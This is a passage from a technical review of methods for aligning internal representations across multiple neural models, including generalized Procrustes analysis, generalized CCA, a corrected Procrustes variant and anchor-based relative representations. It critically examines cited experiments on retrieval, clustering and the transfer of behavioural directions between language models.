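Rotations also make similarity scores easier to interpret. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of artificial representations with a known correlation and tried to recover that correlation from held-out points. On average, the measured similarity was 0.004 too low with a rotation and 0.063 too high with an unrestricted linear map. The linear map's overestimate was largest where the true correlation was moderate or low.

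### Local optima and arbitrary axes

GPA's error always converges, but not necessarily to its lowest possible value. Bandeira, Khoo and Singer (2014), in *Open problem*, warn that popular iterative methods for such problems often get trapped in local minima, and that it is usually impossible to tell whether this has happened.

A made-up example with five models and five inputs shows how GPA can get stuck. Each model places three inputs at the origin and responds to the other two, sharing one with the model before it and the other with the model after it, so the models form a ring. Each model's coordinates are rotated 72° further than those of the model before. Undoing these rotations would make all the shared activations match exactly. But if GPA starts from the raw coordinates, matching a model to its two neighbours would require 72° rotations in opposite directions. These cancel, so GPA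 leaves every model unchanged. Real models have far more in common, which should make this problem rarer. A researcher can check for it by starting GPA from several sets of random rotations and comparing the final errors.

Finding the exact solution is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case (Ling, 2021). However, *Near-Optimal Bounds for Generalized Orthogonal Procrustes Problem via Generalized Power Method* (Ling, 2021) proves that the alternating steps reach the global optimum if the noise is low enough and they start from a suitable point, obtained from a singular value decomposition of all the tables together. The proof assumes that every table is a rotated copy of one underlying table plus random noise. Language models also differ in systematic ways, so the theorem does not guarantee success for them.

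Even the global optimum does not fix the axes of a common space, but here the only freedom left is to rotate or reflect the whole space. Any score that compares models coordinate by coordinate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Distances, angles and retrieval accuracy are unaffected by that choice.

### Preparing the activations

Researchers have to deal with differences in average, scale and width before they can fit rotations. Shang's group measured how much the averages matter. They whitened the activations of 44 image and language models, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions, then fitted rotations between pairs of models and added each model's own average back. For two language models given the same caption, the mean cosine similarity was 0.36. For the difference between two captions, where the averages cancel out, it was 0.73. A difference in averages can therefore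 hide much of the agreement between two models.

A model with longer activations has more influence on U. If one model's activations are ten times as long as the others', the consensus is close to a copy of that model, which then effectively serves as a pivot. Hosseini's group avoids this by dividing each table by its overall size, ‖Xₘ‖. Achara's group standardizes each model's activations.

When models differ in width, padding the narrower ones' representations with zeros maps them into the shared space without losing information, but translating into a narrower model still means dropping coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead keeps only each model's main directions of variation, which discards some information, though part of that may be noise. In a test with nine encoders for images, text and sound, Achara and colleagues found a mean retrieval accuracy of 53.7% with PCA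 and 48.3% with zero-padding.

Both options have problems when there are few texts. After centring, N texts span at most N − 1 directions. If the activations have more dimensions than that, the texts do not determine how to rotate the remaining directions, so that part of the Procrustes solution is arbitrary. With PCA, any component beyond the first N − 1 has zero variance.

### Why two models gain nothing from a joint fit

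With only two models, U is (X₁Ω₁ + X₂Ω₂)/2, and the objective becomes

½‖X₁Ω₁ − X₂Ω₂‖² = ½‖X₁Ω₁Ω₂ᵀ − X₂‖².

The second form follows because multiplying by Ω₂ᵀ doesn't change lengths. The error depends only on the product Ω₁Ω₂ᵀ, which maps model 1 to model 2. The best choice for this product is the standard pairwise Procrustes rotation, so a joint fit can give different translations from pairwise fitting only when there are at least three models.

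This can be used to check experiments. Achara's group fitted two image models, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, to each other after replacing some of the fitting images with outlines. They then trained a classifier on one model and tested it on activations translated from the other. With half the images replaced, accuracy was 69.9% for the pairwise rotation and 71.9% for GPA. With three quarters replaced, it was 63.0% and 67.0%. In theory, the two methods should give equal accuracy in each case, so the gaps must come from a procedural detail, such as stopping the iteration early or evaluating the classifier in different coordinates. A difference of a few points between GPA and pairwise rotations in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that joint fitting helps.

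### How further models strengthen a weak pair

With more models, joint fitting can help by reducing noise. Suppose each model's rotated activation is a common signal plus noise that is independent across models. Averaging M models keeps the signal and divides the noise variance by M. Rotating a noisy model towards this average is easier than rotating it towards a single, equally noisy model.

This may be why, in Achara and colleagues' experiment with outline images, the weak pair (a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer) improved each time the researchers added ordinary models and refitted the shared space.

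Besides averaging out noise, however, the added models brought in information that the outlines lacked, because they had learned from the original photographs, and the test used photographs. A single strong model, used as a pivot with two separately fitted rotations, might have helped in the same way. The experiment didn't include this comparison, so it shows that extra models can repair a poor link but not how much of the repair depends on fitting all of them jointly.

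### Adding a model with one rotation

Once U exists, adding a new model takes only one more Procrustes fit, from the model's activations to U. Matrix multiplication then gives the maps to and from all the older models. This leaves the space unchanged, so a probe trained in it still works on the older models. Researchers can also test a claim on the new model as a held-out case, because it had no influence on the space.

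Achara and colleagues compared this shortcut with a complete refit. They added four image models to base sets of three or five models and measured how well classifiers transferred between the new model and the old ones. The complete refit gave the best accuracy, and the single added rotation came close. The single rotation was also slightly better than fitting separate rotations between the new model and each old one.

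A longer test started with ten image models and added ten more, one at a time, fitting each new rotation on 2,500 images. At five points along the way, accuracy was compared with that of a refit and was on average only 0.2 percentage points lower. With all twenty models in the space, a classifier transferred between two of them was right 62.6% of the time on average. This stability would be expected when the first ten models already give a good average, and it may not carry over to a space that starts from two or three poorly matched models.

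### Agreement by direction and by input

GPA rotates a model's entire activation into the shared space, including the parts that no other model shares, so not every direction in the space is shared. To find the shared directions, Shang's group whitened the activations, ran GPA, and averaged the covariance between rotated activations over all pairs of different models. Each eigenvector of the resulting matrix is a direction in the space, and its eigenvalue is the average correlation between models along that direction. Directions with high eigenvalues are therefore shared across models, while those with low eigenvalues are private to individual models.

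The researchers chose these directions without using any labels. They then trained linear classifiers to recognise image categories from either the shared or the private directions. With equal numbers of directions, the shared ones gave higher accuracy. Using a nonlinear measure, they also found a substantial relationship between the shared and private directions, so the two are not independent sources of information.

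Researchers can also use a shared space to find which inputs the models agree on. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, built one for twelve language models from the OpenLLaMA, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used varied six-word sentences and padded the models' representations with zeros so that all had the same width. To test the space, they measured how often one model's representation of a sentence retrieved the same sentence in another model, from among 300 held-out sentences. A random guess would be right 0.33% of the time. For nine of the twelve models, accuracy averaged over the other eleven was between 86% and 97%.

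The exceptions were Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7B and 14B, which scored 55%, 65% and 70%, even though the 0.5B and 3B versions both exceeded 92%. The cause may be the length of their vectors rather than the content. These three models' coordinates are unusually close to those of the other models, as they would be if their vectors were short, and the study ranked candidates by straight-line distance, which is sensitive to length. Ranking by angle, which ignores length, would show whether this is the cause.

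The agreement score for a single input j is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of models in the shared space,

Sⱼ = 1/(M(M−1)) Σ cos(yₘⱼ, yₙⱼ),

where yₘⱼ is model m's rotated activation for input j and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different models. Once the rotations are fixed, the score does not depend on which other inputs are in the test set. Sentences about everyday actions and places, such as someone going into the living room, scored highest. Technical and biomedical statements, sentence fragments and text written for search engines scored lowest.

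Saha and colleagues then tested how the score varied with each property of the sentences, holding the other properties constant. Agreement was higher for sentences that were more predictable to a language model (partial correlation 0.19) and for sentences that were easier to picture (0.14). These effects are real but small, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation that the other properties leave unexplained.

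As a control, Saha's group computed the same scores for networks with random weights. For image models, these scores were largely uncorrelated with those from trained models, so agreement on particular images reflects learning and not just network design. For language models, a weak positive correlation remained. The group suggests that some agreement comes from the initial weights or from how tokenizers split the text. Studies of agreement between language models therefore need an untrained baseline.

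Hosseini's group used a similar score, the distance between each model's rotated activation and the consensus. They fitted GPA to three of four image models and tested whether the fourth was further from their consensus on images where the three disagreed more. Across 1,024 images, the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.43, depending on which model they left out. This suggests that some images tend to divide models in general, but the score from three models only roughly predicts how far a fourth will be from their consensus.

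### Five small language models

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, tested GPA on five language models using only a laptop. Four of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B, are transformers, the usual design, in which each token can draw directly on any earlier token. The fifth, Mamba-1.4B, compresses everything it has read into a summary of fixed size.

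The researchers wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, and later a second set of 200 to replicate the results. For the main comparison, they excluded source code and non-English text, which left 160 texts per set, and averaged each model's activations over all the tokens of a text. They fitted the maps on 128 texts and tested them on the remaining 32, repeating this so that every text was in the test set once. A random guess among the 32 would be right 3.1% of the time. For GPA, they first reduced each model's activations to 100 dimensions with PCA. They compared GPA with separate least-squares maps between every pair of models.

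| Layer and texts | Pairwise least squares | GPA after PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, first set | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| Final layer, second set | 85.4% | 92.8% |
| 25 to 75% of depth, first set | 56 to 67% | 26 to 40% |

At the final layer, every pair of models scored between 77% and 99% through the shared space. Qwen and Mamba were the weakest pair on the first set, at just under 80%. But the best pairwise map, between Mamba and SmolLM2, scored 97%, so the difference in design is not a major obstacle.

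The shared space's apparent advantage at the final layer may not come from joint fitting, because the comparison changes several things at once. The shared space uses rotations after PCA, while the pairwise maps are unrestricted regressions between full activations. A regression between two models of width 2,048 has about 4.2 million weights, estimated here from 128 texts, while a rotation in 100 dimensions has 4,950 free parameters. The regression was therefore far more likely to overfit, whether or not a third model was involved.

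Evidence from other models suggests that the type of map explains most of the gain. For the monolingual models of Zhou and colleagues, rotations also beat affine maps on retrieval, even though each map was fitted to only two models. The gap grew to 11 points when the candidates included the sentences used for fitting. For the ten sentence encoders of Achara's group, joint rotations were hardly better than separate ones. Gabriel and colleagues would have needed to test pairwise rotations after the same PCA to isolate the effect of joint fitting.

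### The poor results in the middle layers

Gabriel's group concludes from the last row of the table that models differ from one another in their middle layers and converge only at the end. That is hard to reconcile with other results. In the monolingual models, rotations worked best in the middle layers, and Shang's group, using rotations on whitened activations, found high agreement between language models in the middle and deep layers.

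A more likely explanation is that the activations vary mostly along two directions, which account for 98 to 99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers. Squared error weights each direction by its variance, so nearly all of the fit goes into matching these two, and they also dominate the angles that decide retrieval. A rotation cannot shrink them, whereas a least-squares map can change the relative scale of different directions. Whitening the activations before GPA would test this explanation. In middle layers, where much interpretability work takes place, GPA on raw activations may fail even if the models have a lot in common.

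### Apparent signals and a failed router

Gabriel and colleagues checked their own findings unusually thoroughly, and several failed. At first, similarities between categories of text seemed to match closely across the five models, with a correlation of 0.91. Most of this came from source code and non-English text, which are far from everything else in every model. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.81, while randomly shuffled category labels gave 0.63 on average. The match held up better for individual texts, where distances at the final layer correlated at about 0.65 across models, compared with zero after shuffling.

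Retrieval accuracy was 99% at the first layer, before the models had done any processing, because the models were reading the same words. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 200 dimensions because the 128 centred texts span at most 127 directions. The plateau therefore doesn't show how many dimensions the models share.

When the researchers gave Pythia 48 questions, a question's nearest neighbour in the shared space had the same outcome, right or wrong, 89.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The space could have achieved this by separating arithmetic from factual questions, because Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of the 24 factual ones correctly. Among factual questions alone, the figure was 83.3% against a baseline of 77.3%, which is no clear difference, although with only three wrong answers this test could easily have missed a weak signal. Any probe trained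 in a shared space carries the same risk of detecting a topic instead of the intended property.

The researchers also tried using the space to send each question to the most suitable model. Their router distinguished arithmetic from factual questions with 97.9% accuracy, but then chose Qwen every time. They looked for a task where one of the three weaker models would be the better choice and found none among four types. We can learn little about the shared space from this result, because Qwen and SmolLM2 were the two best models on every task and never more than four points apart, so choosing a model by task type could improve results by almost nothing. Choosing between these two for each question could still help if they fail on different questions.

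### Inputs unlike the fitting texts

A rotation fitted on one kind of text may not work on another. Gabriel's group fitted a space on the eight categories of ordinary prose and tested it on new kinds of text, with ten candidates at a time, so chance was 10%. Commands and plain lists reached 90%, but mathematical expressions reached only 30%. Prose full of numbers scored 81%, while notation with many symbols and few numbers scored 24%, so numbers were not the main problem. These figures are rough because there were ten texts of each kind, but the gap is large.

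When the researchers added source code and non-English text to the fit, accuracy on held-out texts of these two kinds rose from 45% to 84%, while accuracy on the original categories fell by two percentage points. They did not report the same test for mathematical notation.

Saha's group found a similar limit with images. When they left all animals or all birds out of the fit, the agreement scores for those images were largely uncorrelated with the scores from a fit that included them. But fitting on birds alone gave nearly the same scores for birds as fitting on everything. So in their language results, technical sentences may score low either because the models represent them differently or because the fitting set contained too few sentences like them. Refitting the space with many more technical sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

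## Shared spaces that trade geometry for agreement

GPA maps the parts of an activation that have no counterpart in the other models into the shared space without shrinking them, and these parts keep different models' activations for the same text apart. Suppose every activation is the sum of a part that all models share and a private part that is unrelated to the other models' private parts. Then, even if the shared parts align perfectly, the average cosine similarity between two models' activations for the same text is roughly the fraction of the variance that they share.

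A made-up example with four texts and three models shows the problem.

| Text | Models 1 and 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: positive, formal, question | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 2: positive, informal, statement | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| 3: negative, formal, statement | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| 4: negative, informal, question | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

In all three models, the first coordinate represents sentiment. The second, larger coordinate represents formality in models 1 and 2, but separates questions from statements in model 3. GPA leaves all the coordinates unchanged, although flipping model 3's second axis would fit equally well. Between models 1 and 3, the cosine similarity is 1 for texts 1 and 2, where the formality and question coordinates happen to match, and −0.6 for texts 3 and 4. The average is 0.2, which is also sentiment's share of the variance. Text 3 in model 1 has the same coordinates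 as text 4 in model 3, so retrieval returns text 4 instead of text 3.

### Generalized canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, looks for the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. Generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) extends it to more sets, but there are several ways to do so. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, describe five criteria that coincide for two sets and diverge for three or more. Maximising the sum of all pairwise correlations sounds like the obvious choice, but *Stimulus-Informed Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis for Group Analysis of Neural Responses* (2024) notes that this problem is NP-hard. A variant known as MAXVAR has an exact solution. It minimises

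Σₘ ‖XₘQₘ − G‖², subject to GᵀG = I.

Xₘ is again model m's centred table of activations, Qₘ is its linear map into the shared space, and G is a consensus table with one row per text and D columns. The sum is the same as in GPA, but GCCA allows any linear map and instead requires the columns of G to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. Without this requirement, setting every map and G to zero would make the sum zero, its lowest possible value.

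For a fixed G, the best Qₘ is the least-squares regression of G on model m's activations. Its prediction is PₘG, where Pₘ = Xₘ(XₘᵀXₘ)⁻¹Xₘᵀ projects any pattern of values over the texts onto the patterns that model m can produce linearly. The squared error left for model m is D − tr(GᵀPₘG), so minimising the total error means maximising

tr(Gᵀ(P₁ + … + P_M)G).

The best columns of G are therefore the D eigenvectors of P₁ + … + P_M with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the sum, over the models, of the fraction of that pattern's variance that each model can predict. It is M if every model can reproduce the pattern exactly, and 1 if one model can and the others cannot predict it at all.

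In the example, sentiment has an eigenvalue of 3, formality 2, and question versus statement 1. With D = 1, GCCA keeps sentiment and drops the other two, although they make up 80% of the variance in the models that have them. Every text then has the same position in all three models, so the matched similarity rises from 0.2 to 1, but texts 1 and 2 become indistinguishable, as do texts 3 and 4. With D = 2, formality returns for models 1 and 2, but model 3 has zero in that coordinate for every text. GCCA can therefore improve retrieval only if the remaining directions are enough to distinguish the texts.

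CCA chooses directions without regard to their variance. Karakasis and Saad give the example of a mobile phone at the boundary between two cells. Both base stations receive its faint signal along with much stronger signals from phones nearby. CCA can recover the faint signal because it is the only one that both stations receive. The same property could help with language models, where a concept of interest may account for very little of the variance. GPA gives such a concept little weight, and principal component analysis may discard it before the fit.

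GCCA pays for this by changing distances and angles within each model, because its maps enlarge directions of low variance and shrink those of high variance. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, show that for two models, CCA amounts to whitening both sets of activations and then rotating one onto the other. They also define a partial whitening,

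X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)),

which leaves centred activations unchanged at α = 1 and whitens them fully at α = 0. A researcher can therefore choose how much geometry to give up. Shang's group whitened activations before fitting rotations, so their complete maps from raw activations do not preserve distances either.

Achara and colleagues write GCCA as minimising the squared differences between every pair of models' mapped activations. They state the objective with raw activations, but their proof and algorithm use whitened ones. Whitening is essential because, with raw activations and their constraint on the maps, directions in which the activations hardly vary could give a low error. With whitened activations, their solution gives the same directions as the consensus form above, up to the scale of each column.

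### Agreement by chance

Maps this flexible can also produce apparent agreement between unrelated models. For example, two such models might each have 600-dimensional activations and be compared on 1,000 texts. After centring, the possible patterns of values across the texts form a 999-dimensional space, and each model's activations span a 600-dimensional subspace of it. These two subspaces must share at least 600 + 600 − 999 = 201 dimensions, so CCA would find at least 201 perfectly correlated directions.

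Karakasis and Saad warn that a high correlation may come from the transformations rather than from anything the data share. They give conditions under which CCA recovers the common part of two noiseless datasets. The common patterns and both sets of private patterns must be linearly independent, though they need not be orthogonal. This requires at least as many texts as there are common and private directions combined. Studies that use a few hundred texts and activations with thousands of dimensions fall far short of this requirement unless they reduce the dimensions first.

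A permutation test can help decide how many directions to keep. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GCCA to look for a subspace shared by the layers of a single model. Its test shuffles the data to break the match between layers while preserving each layer's covariance, then keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the shuffled data. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test to languages within one model, scoring each direction on held-out texts by its weakest correlation between any two languages. In the three-model example, formality has the second-largest eigenvalue but would fail this test because model 3 does not represent it.

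### Correcting a space of rotations

Achara and colleagues propose a compromise, Geometry-Corrected Procrustes Alignment (GCPA), which starts from rotations and then relaxes them:

1. Fit GPA, rotate every model's activations into the shared space, and scale each one to length 1. Call the result for model m and text i ûₘᵢ.
2. For each text, average these vectors over all the models and scale the average to length 1. This gives the text's consensus direction, cᵢ.
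3. Train one small neural network, shared by all the models, to move each ûₘᵢ towards cᵢ. The network computes a correction, adds it to ûₘᵢ and rescales the sum to length 1. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between this output and cᵢ.
4. Penalise large moves. If d is one minus the cosine similarity between the output and ûₘᵢ, the penalty is λ · max(0, d − τ). Moves within the tolerance τ are free, and λ sets the cost of going further.

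After training, the network needs only one model's activation for a new text. The other models influence the result through what the network learned from their average.

Moving representations towards the consensus raises each model's agreement with the others. If M unit vectors have an average cosine similarity of r with their consensus, their average similarity with one another is (Mr² − 1)/(M − 1), by an identity that Achara's group proves. For ten models, increasing r from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the pairwise average from 0.60 to 0.79.

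The three-model example shows how a shared network does this. The vector (−1, −2) belongs to text 4 in models 1 and 2 but to text 3 in model 3. The network's input does not identify the source model, so the network gives the same output in all three cases. Without a penalty, the best output points along (−3, −0.67), and by symmetry (−1, 2) moves to (−3, 0.67). The network has learned to shrink the second coordinate, whose meaning differs between models. This raises the similarity between models 1 and 3 from −0.6 to 0.91 for texts 3 and 4, but retrieval still confuses the two texts, so better agreement does not guarantee better retrieval.

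With the correction, translations are also no longer exactly cycle-consistent, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge. Translating through an intermediate model and re-entering the shared space applies the network twice, rather than once as in a direct translation.

### Retrieval across ten languages

Achara's group compared the methods on their ten single-language encoders, using translated sentences from TED talks. The table gives the average R@1 over all ordered language pairs and the R@1 for the worst pair.

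| Method | Average | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rotations | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| GPA | 43.3% | 23.6% |
| GCCA | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| GCPA | 50.3% | 31.4% |

Almost all of the gain over pairwise rotations comes from relaxing the rotation constraint, not from fitting the maps jointly. The worst pair gains slightly more than the average. The ranking was the same with three and with five languages. No experiment compared GCCA with ordinary CCA fitted to each pair, so the results do not show that GCCA's advantage depends on having more than two models.

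This differs from the results for Zhou and colleagues' monolingual models, where flexible affine maps retrieved fewer sentences than rotations did. A likely reason is that an affine map leaves the target model's activations unchanged. It has to predict everything in them, including parts that the source model lacks, and those parts still affect the angles used to compare candidates. GCCA transforms both models' activations and removes the directions they do not share before comparing them.

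The correction helped more when the models represented different kinds of data. In a collection of photographs with written and spoken captions, matching a speech model's representation of a caption against an image model's representations of the photographs retrieved the right photograph 14 to 15% of the time with rotations and 29% with GCPA. This would be expected if private information is the obstacle, since a recording contains the speaker's voice and a photograph contains visual detail that no caption mentions.

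### Clustering and shuffled pairs

Achara's group also tested whether alignment makes categories easier to find without labels. They took short user requests from 60 categories of intent, such as setting an alarm, and ran a clustering algorithm separately on each of the ten models' mapped representations. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement with the true categories and is about 0 for random clusters. It was 0.198 both without alignment and with GPA, 0.194 with GCCA and 0.300 with GCPA.

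GPA could hardly have changed the result, because the clusters depend only on distances. The gain from GCPA is substantial, but it may be an ensemble effect. The network learns to predict the average of ten models, and an average often separates categories better than any single model does. Clustering the consensus directions themselves would show how much of the gain comes from averaging.

To test how bad data affects the methods, the group shuffled 75% of the training sentences in each of three languages, so that most no longer matched their translations. GCCA lost more retrieval accuracy than the other methods. GPA lost slightly less than GCPA on average, but GCPA still had the highest accuracy. The group repeated the test on the captioned photographs with ten models, shuffling the data for five of them.

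| Share of pairs shuffled | GPA | GCCA | GCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.6% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| 50% | 19.9% | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 75% | 9.1% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 5.6% |

GCPA's lead over GPA shrinks from 8.1 points to 1.5, but only because accuracy falls sharply for every method. GCPA stays 30 to 40% ahead in relative terms. The correction seems to tolerate wrong pairs well if there are enough models and half of them have intact data.

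### A consensus of two

The correction lowered accuracy with only two weakly related models. In the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 experiment, where outlines replaced three quarters of the fitting images, the transferred classifier was 56.8% accurate with GCPA, 63.0% with the pairwise rotation, and 67.0% with GPA.

The paper does not explain why GPA and the pairwise rotation, which share an optimum for two models, scored differently. It says that classifier tests use the original features without principal component analysis, and that the method pads models to a common width. A ViT-B/16 has 768 features and a ResNet-50 has 2,048, so padding would leave 1,280 directions that the fit does not determine. The scores might differ because the two implementations treat those directions differently, but this is a guess.

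GCPA's loss of 10.2 points against GPA is harder to attribute to such details, and may come from how it forms the consensus. With two models, the consensus is the midpoint between their vectors. If a photograph in one model is paired with an outline in the other, the midpoint represents neither well, and the network learns to reproduce it. Achara and colleagues similarly note that the correction can reinforce a mismatch. Discarding the length of each vector may also contribute, since they found that restoring the lengths consistently improved the transferred classifiers. In a related test with a weak pair, GCPA was unstable with very few models but overtook GPA as models trained on ordinary photographs were added.

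In larger sets, too, a model's representation in the corrected space depends on which other models are included. Achara's group tested adding a single image model to a base set of five models. Adding a large DINOv2 model raised classification accuracy on the original five by 1.5 points, while adding a smaller DINOv2 model fed with outlines lowered it by 0.9 points. Under GPA, adding models can change how a model is rotated, but not its internal distances.

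### Differences that the consensus removes

Someone studying how models work may object that the differences between them are what is worth finding. If one of ten models has learned something unusual, perhaps a harmful tendency from its fine-tuning data, a method that rewards agreement will treat it as noise. In the three-model example, the consensus for text 3 lies 30° from models 1 and 2 but 97° from model 3, so the representation from the model with the unusual feature has to move furthest.

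Achara and colleagues describe suppressing noise specific to one kind of data, but Shang and colleagues interpret the private part of a representation as a model's own capabilities. To support this, they transferred information from DINO, an image model that is good at fine visual detail, to CLIP, which matches images with captions. With DINO's representations as an extra input and further training of the text side, CLIP's score on a test of visual detail rose from 19.3% to 26.0%. Evidently, some models have useful information that others lack. But the experiment used DINO's whole representation, so it does not show that the useful information came from the private part.

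They also fine-tuned CLIP to classify images and compared the direction from one image's representation to another's before and after. In the deep layers, the cosine similarity of these directions fell from 1.0 to 0.72, while the similarity of individual images' positions hardly changed. A researcher studying the effects of fine-tuning would want to see such changes in geometry, but training would push the GCPA network to smooth them out.

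The correction also changes the space more than the plain-language summary by Achara and colleagues suggests, which calls the correction small. The penalty discourages large moves of single vectors, but for the ten language encoders, the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variation fell from 518 to 321. The 25 leading directions of the corrected space overlapped with those of the GPA space by at most about 0.05, on a scale where 1 means they span the same subspace. If the measure is the average squared cosine, two random sets of 25 directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.03. Directions that a researcher has identified in the GPA space may therefore have no clear counterpart after the correction.

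A linear probe that works in the corrected space is weak evidence that the original model represents the concept linearly, because the network may have made the concept easier to separate. For a set of image models, a measure of how well categories separate was 0.452 both before alignment and after GPA, but 0.817 after GCPA. The network receives only one model's activation at a time, so it cannot add information about an input that the activation lacks, but it can make the information already there easier to read.

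These drawbacks hardly matter for finding the same text in several models, and GCPA is the better choice for that task if there are enough well-matched models. GCCA is more useful for finding what a set of models has in common, because its eigenvalues rank directions by how widely the models share them. A researcher can also use it to study differences, by subtracting the shared part from each model's activations and examining what remains. GPA is safer for comparing distances within models or finding a model that differs from the rest. Achara's group also recommends considering GPA when a task requires exact geometry. Their claim that GCCA's distortions harm stitching is plausible but untested, because they used GCCA for retrieval and clustering but not in the classifier-transfer experiments.

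## Coordinates defined by reference inputs

Another approach describes each activation by its similarities to the same model's activations for a fixed list of reference inputs, called anchors. Unlike the methods so far, it doesn't fit maps by comparing models with one another. With 300 anchors, every text gets 300 coordinates in every model, whatever the model's width, and the tenth coordinate always measures similarity to the tenth anchor.

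### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. If x is a model's activation for a text and a₁, …, a_N are its activations for the anchors, the text's relative representation is

(cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_N)).

Rotating the model's coordinates does not affect this list, because rotations preserve angles. A made-up example with two anchors shows which other changes matter.

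| Change | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Text | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Rotate everything by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−4, 3) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Double the text's length | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Add (2, 0) to everything | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 4) | (0.78, 0.98) |
| Double every first coordinate | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (6, 4) | (0.83, 0.55) |

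*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that each activation can be rescaled separately without changing the coordinates. The coordinates therefore lose any information that the activations' lengths carried. Subtracting each model's average activation cancels a shift between the models, but not an uneven stretch. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) states that relative representations bring two models into the same space only if the models differ by an angle-preserving transformation. GPA makes much the same assumption.

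Moschella's group tested 300 random anchors on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. They looked up each of 20,000 words in the other set and averaged one divided by the correct word's rank. This score was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, compared with 0.00 for the raw vectors. A classifier of question types transferred less well between four BERT-style language models. Its score averaged 76 out of 100 after transfer, down from 88 on the model it was trained on. Transfer with raw coordinates gave an average of 21.

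### Moving a behavioural direction into an unseen model

Kim and Han (2026), two of the three researchers behind the adapter study, use anchors to transfer directions for behaviours such as refusing a request. Their method in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* has five steps:

1. Give each model the same anchor prompts and record its activation at the last token, in one chosen layer. Subtract the model's average over the anchors, μ, and scale each result to length 1. These are the rows of the model's anchor table, Â.
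2. To place a text in the shared space, subtract μ from its activation, scale the result to length 1 and multiply by Âᵀ.
3. In each source model, average the activations for 100 prompts that show a behaviour and subtract the average for 100 that do not. Scale this direction, v, to length 1 and multiply it by Âᵀ. There is no need to subtract μ, because it cancels in a difference.
4. Average the resulting coordinates over the source models. Rescaled to length 1, this average is the canonical direction, c.
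5. In the unseen model, run only the anchors and compute cÂ. This is a sum of the model's own anchor activations, each weighted by the matching coordinate of c.

The last step only approximately inverts the projection. With a single source model s and an unseen model t, the full procedure maps v to vÂₛᵀÂₜ. Given the same anchors, orthogonal Procrustes would decompose ÂₛᵀÂₜ into UΣVᵀ and use the rotation UVᵀ. The anchor method therefore also maps one model to the other, but it keeps the singular values in Σ, which the rotation drops. If two singular values are 9 and 1, a vector with equal components along the corresponding singular directions ends up 39° from where the rotation would put it, tilted towards the directions in which the anchors vary most.

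Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024) proposed a true inverse in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, using the pseudo-inverse of the unseen model's anchor table. This avoids the lean but requires dividing by the table's singular values. When many anchors are alike, some of these values are tiny, and dividing by them amplifies noise. The group therefore discards anchors that point in nearly the same or opposite directions, repeats this from several starting points and averages the results. On the question-type task, using few anchors with little overlap gave the best results.

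### Reading ten behaviours

Kim and Han studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, using 300 anchors from 15 benchmark collections. They compared directions for ten behaviours: refusal, mathematics, science, factual questions, sycophancy, toxicity, sentiment, emotion (anger versus joy), gender bias and racial bias. In anchor coordinates, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the first four models, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. Kim and Han do not give the average similarity between directions for different behaviours, which would show how much of the 0.79 is specific to the behaviour.

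They then trained probes on the anchor coordinates of four models and applied them to the fifth. With Gemma excluded as a target, a probe picked the right behaviour out of ten 83% of the time. For telling the two sides of one behaviour apart, the mean AUROC was 0.95. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

For Gemma, the figures were 16% and 0.74. The 16% overstates the failure. The ten-way probe recognised only 1% of Gemma's mathematics prompts, but the two-way mathematics probe had an AUROC of 0.97. Gemma's activations apparently keep much of the relevant order but lie in the wrong region of the shared space.

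The probes may not detect behaviours at all. The toxic examples are online comments and the non-toxic ones are news articles, so a probe could separate them by genre. On the four aligned models, the probes have an AUROC of about 1.00 for toxicity, mathematics and factual questions, where the positive and negative examples come from different datasets. They score lower for sentiment (0.88) and emotion (0.77), where both kinds of example come from the same dataset. Genre cannot explain every high score, though, because the probes score 0.95 for refusal and 1.00 for sycophancy, which also use a single dataset each.

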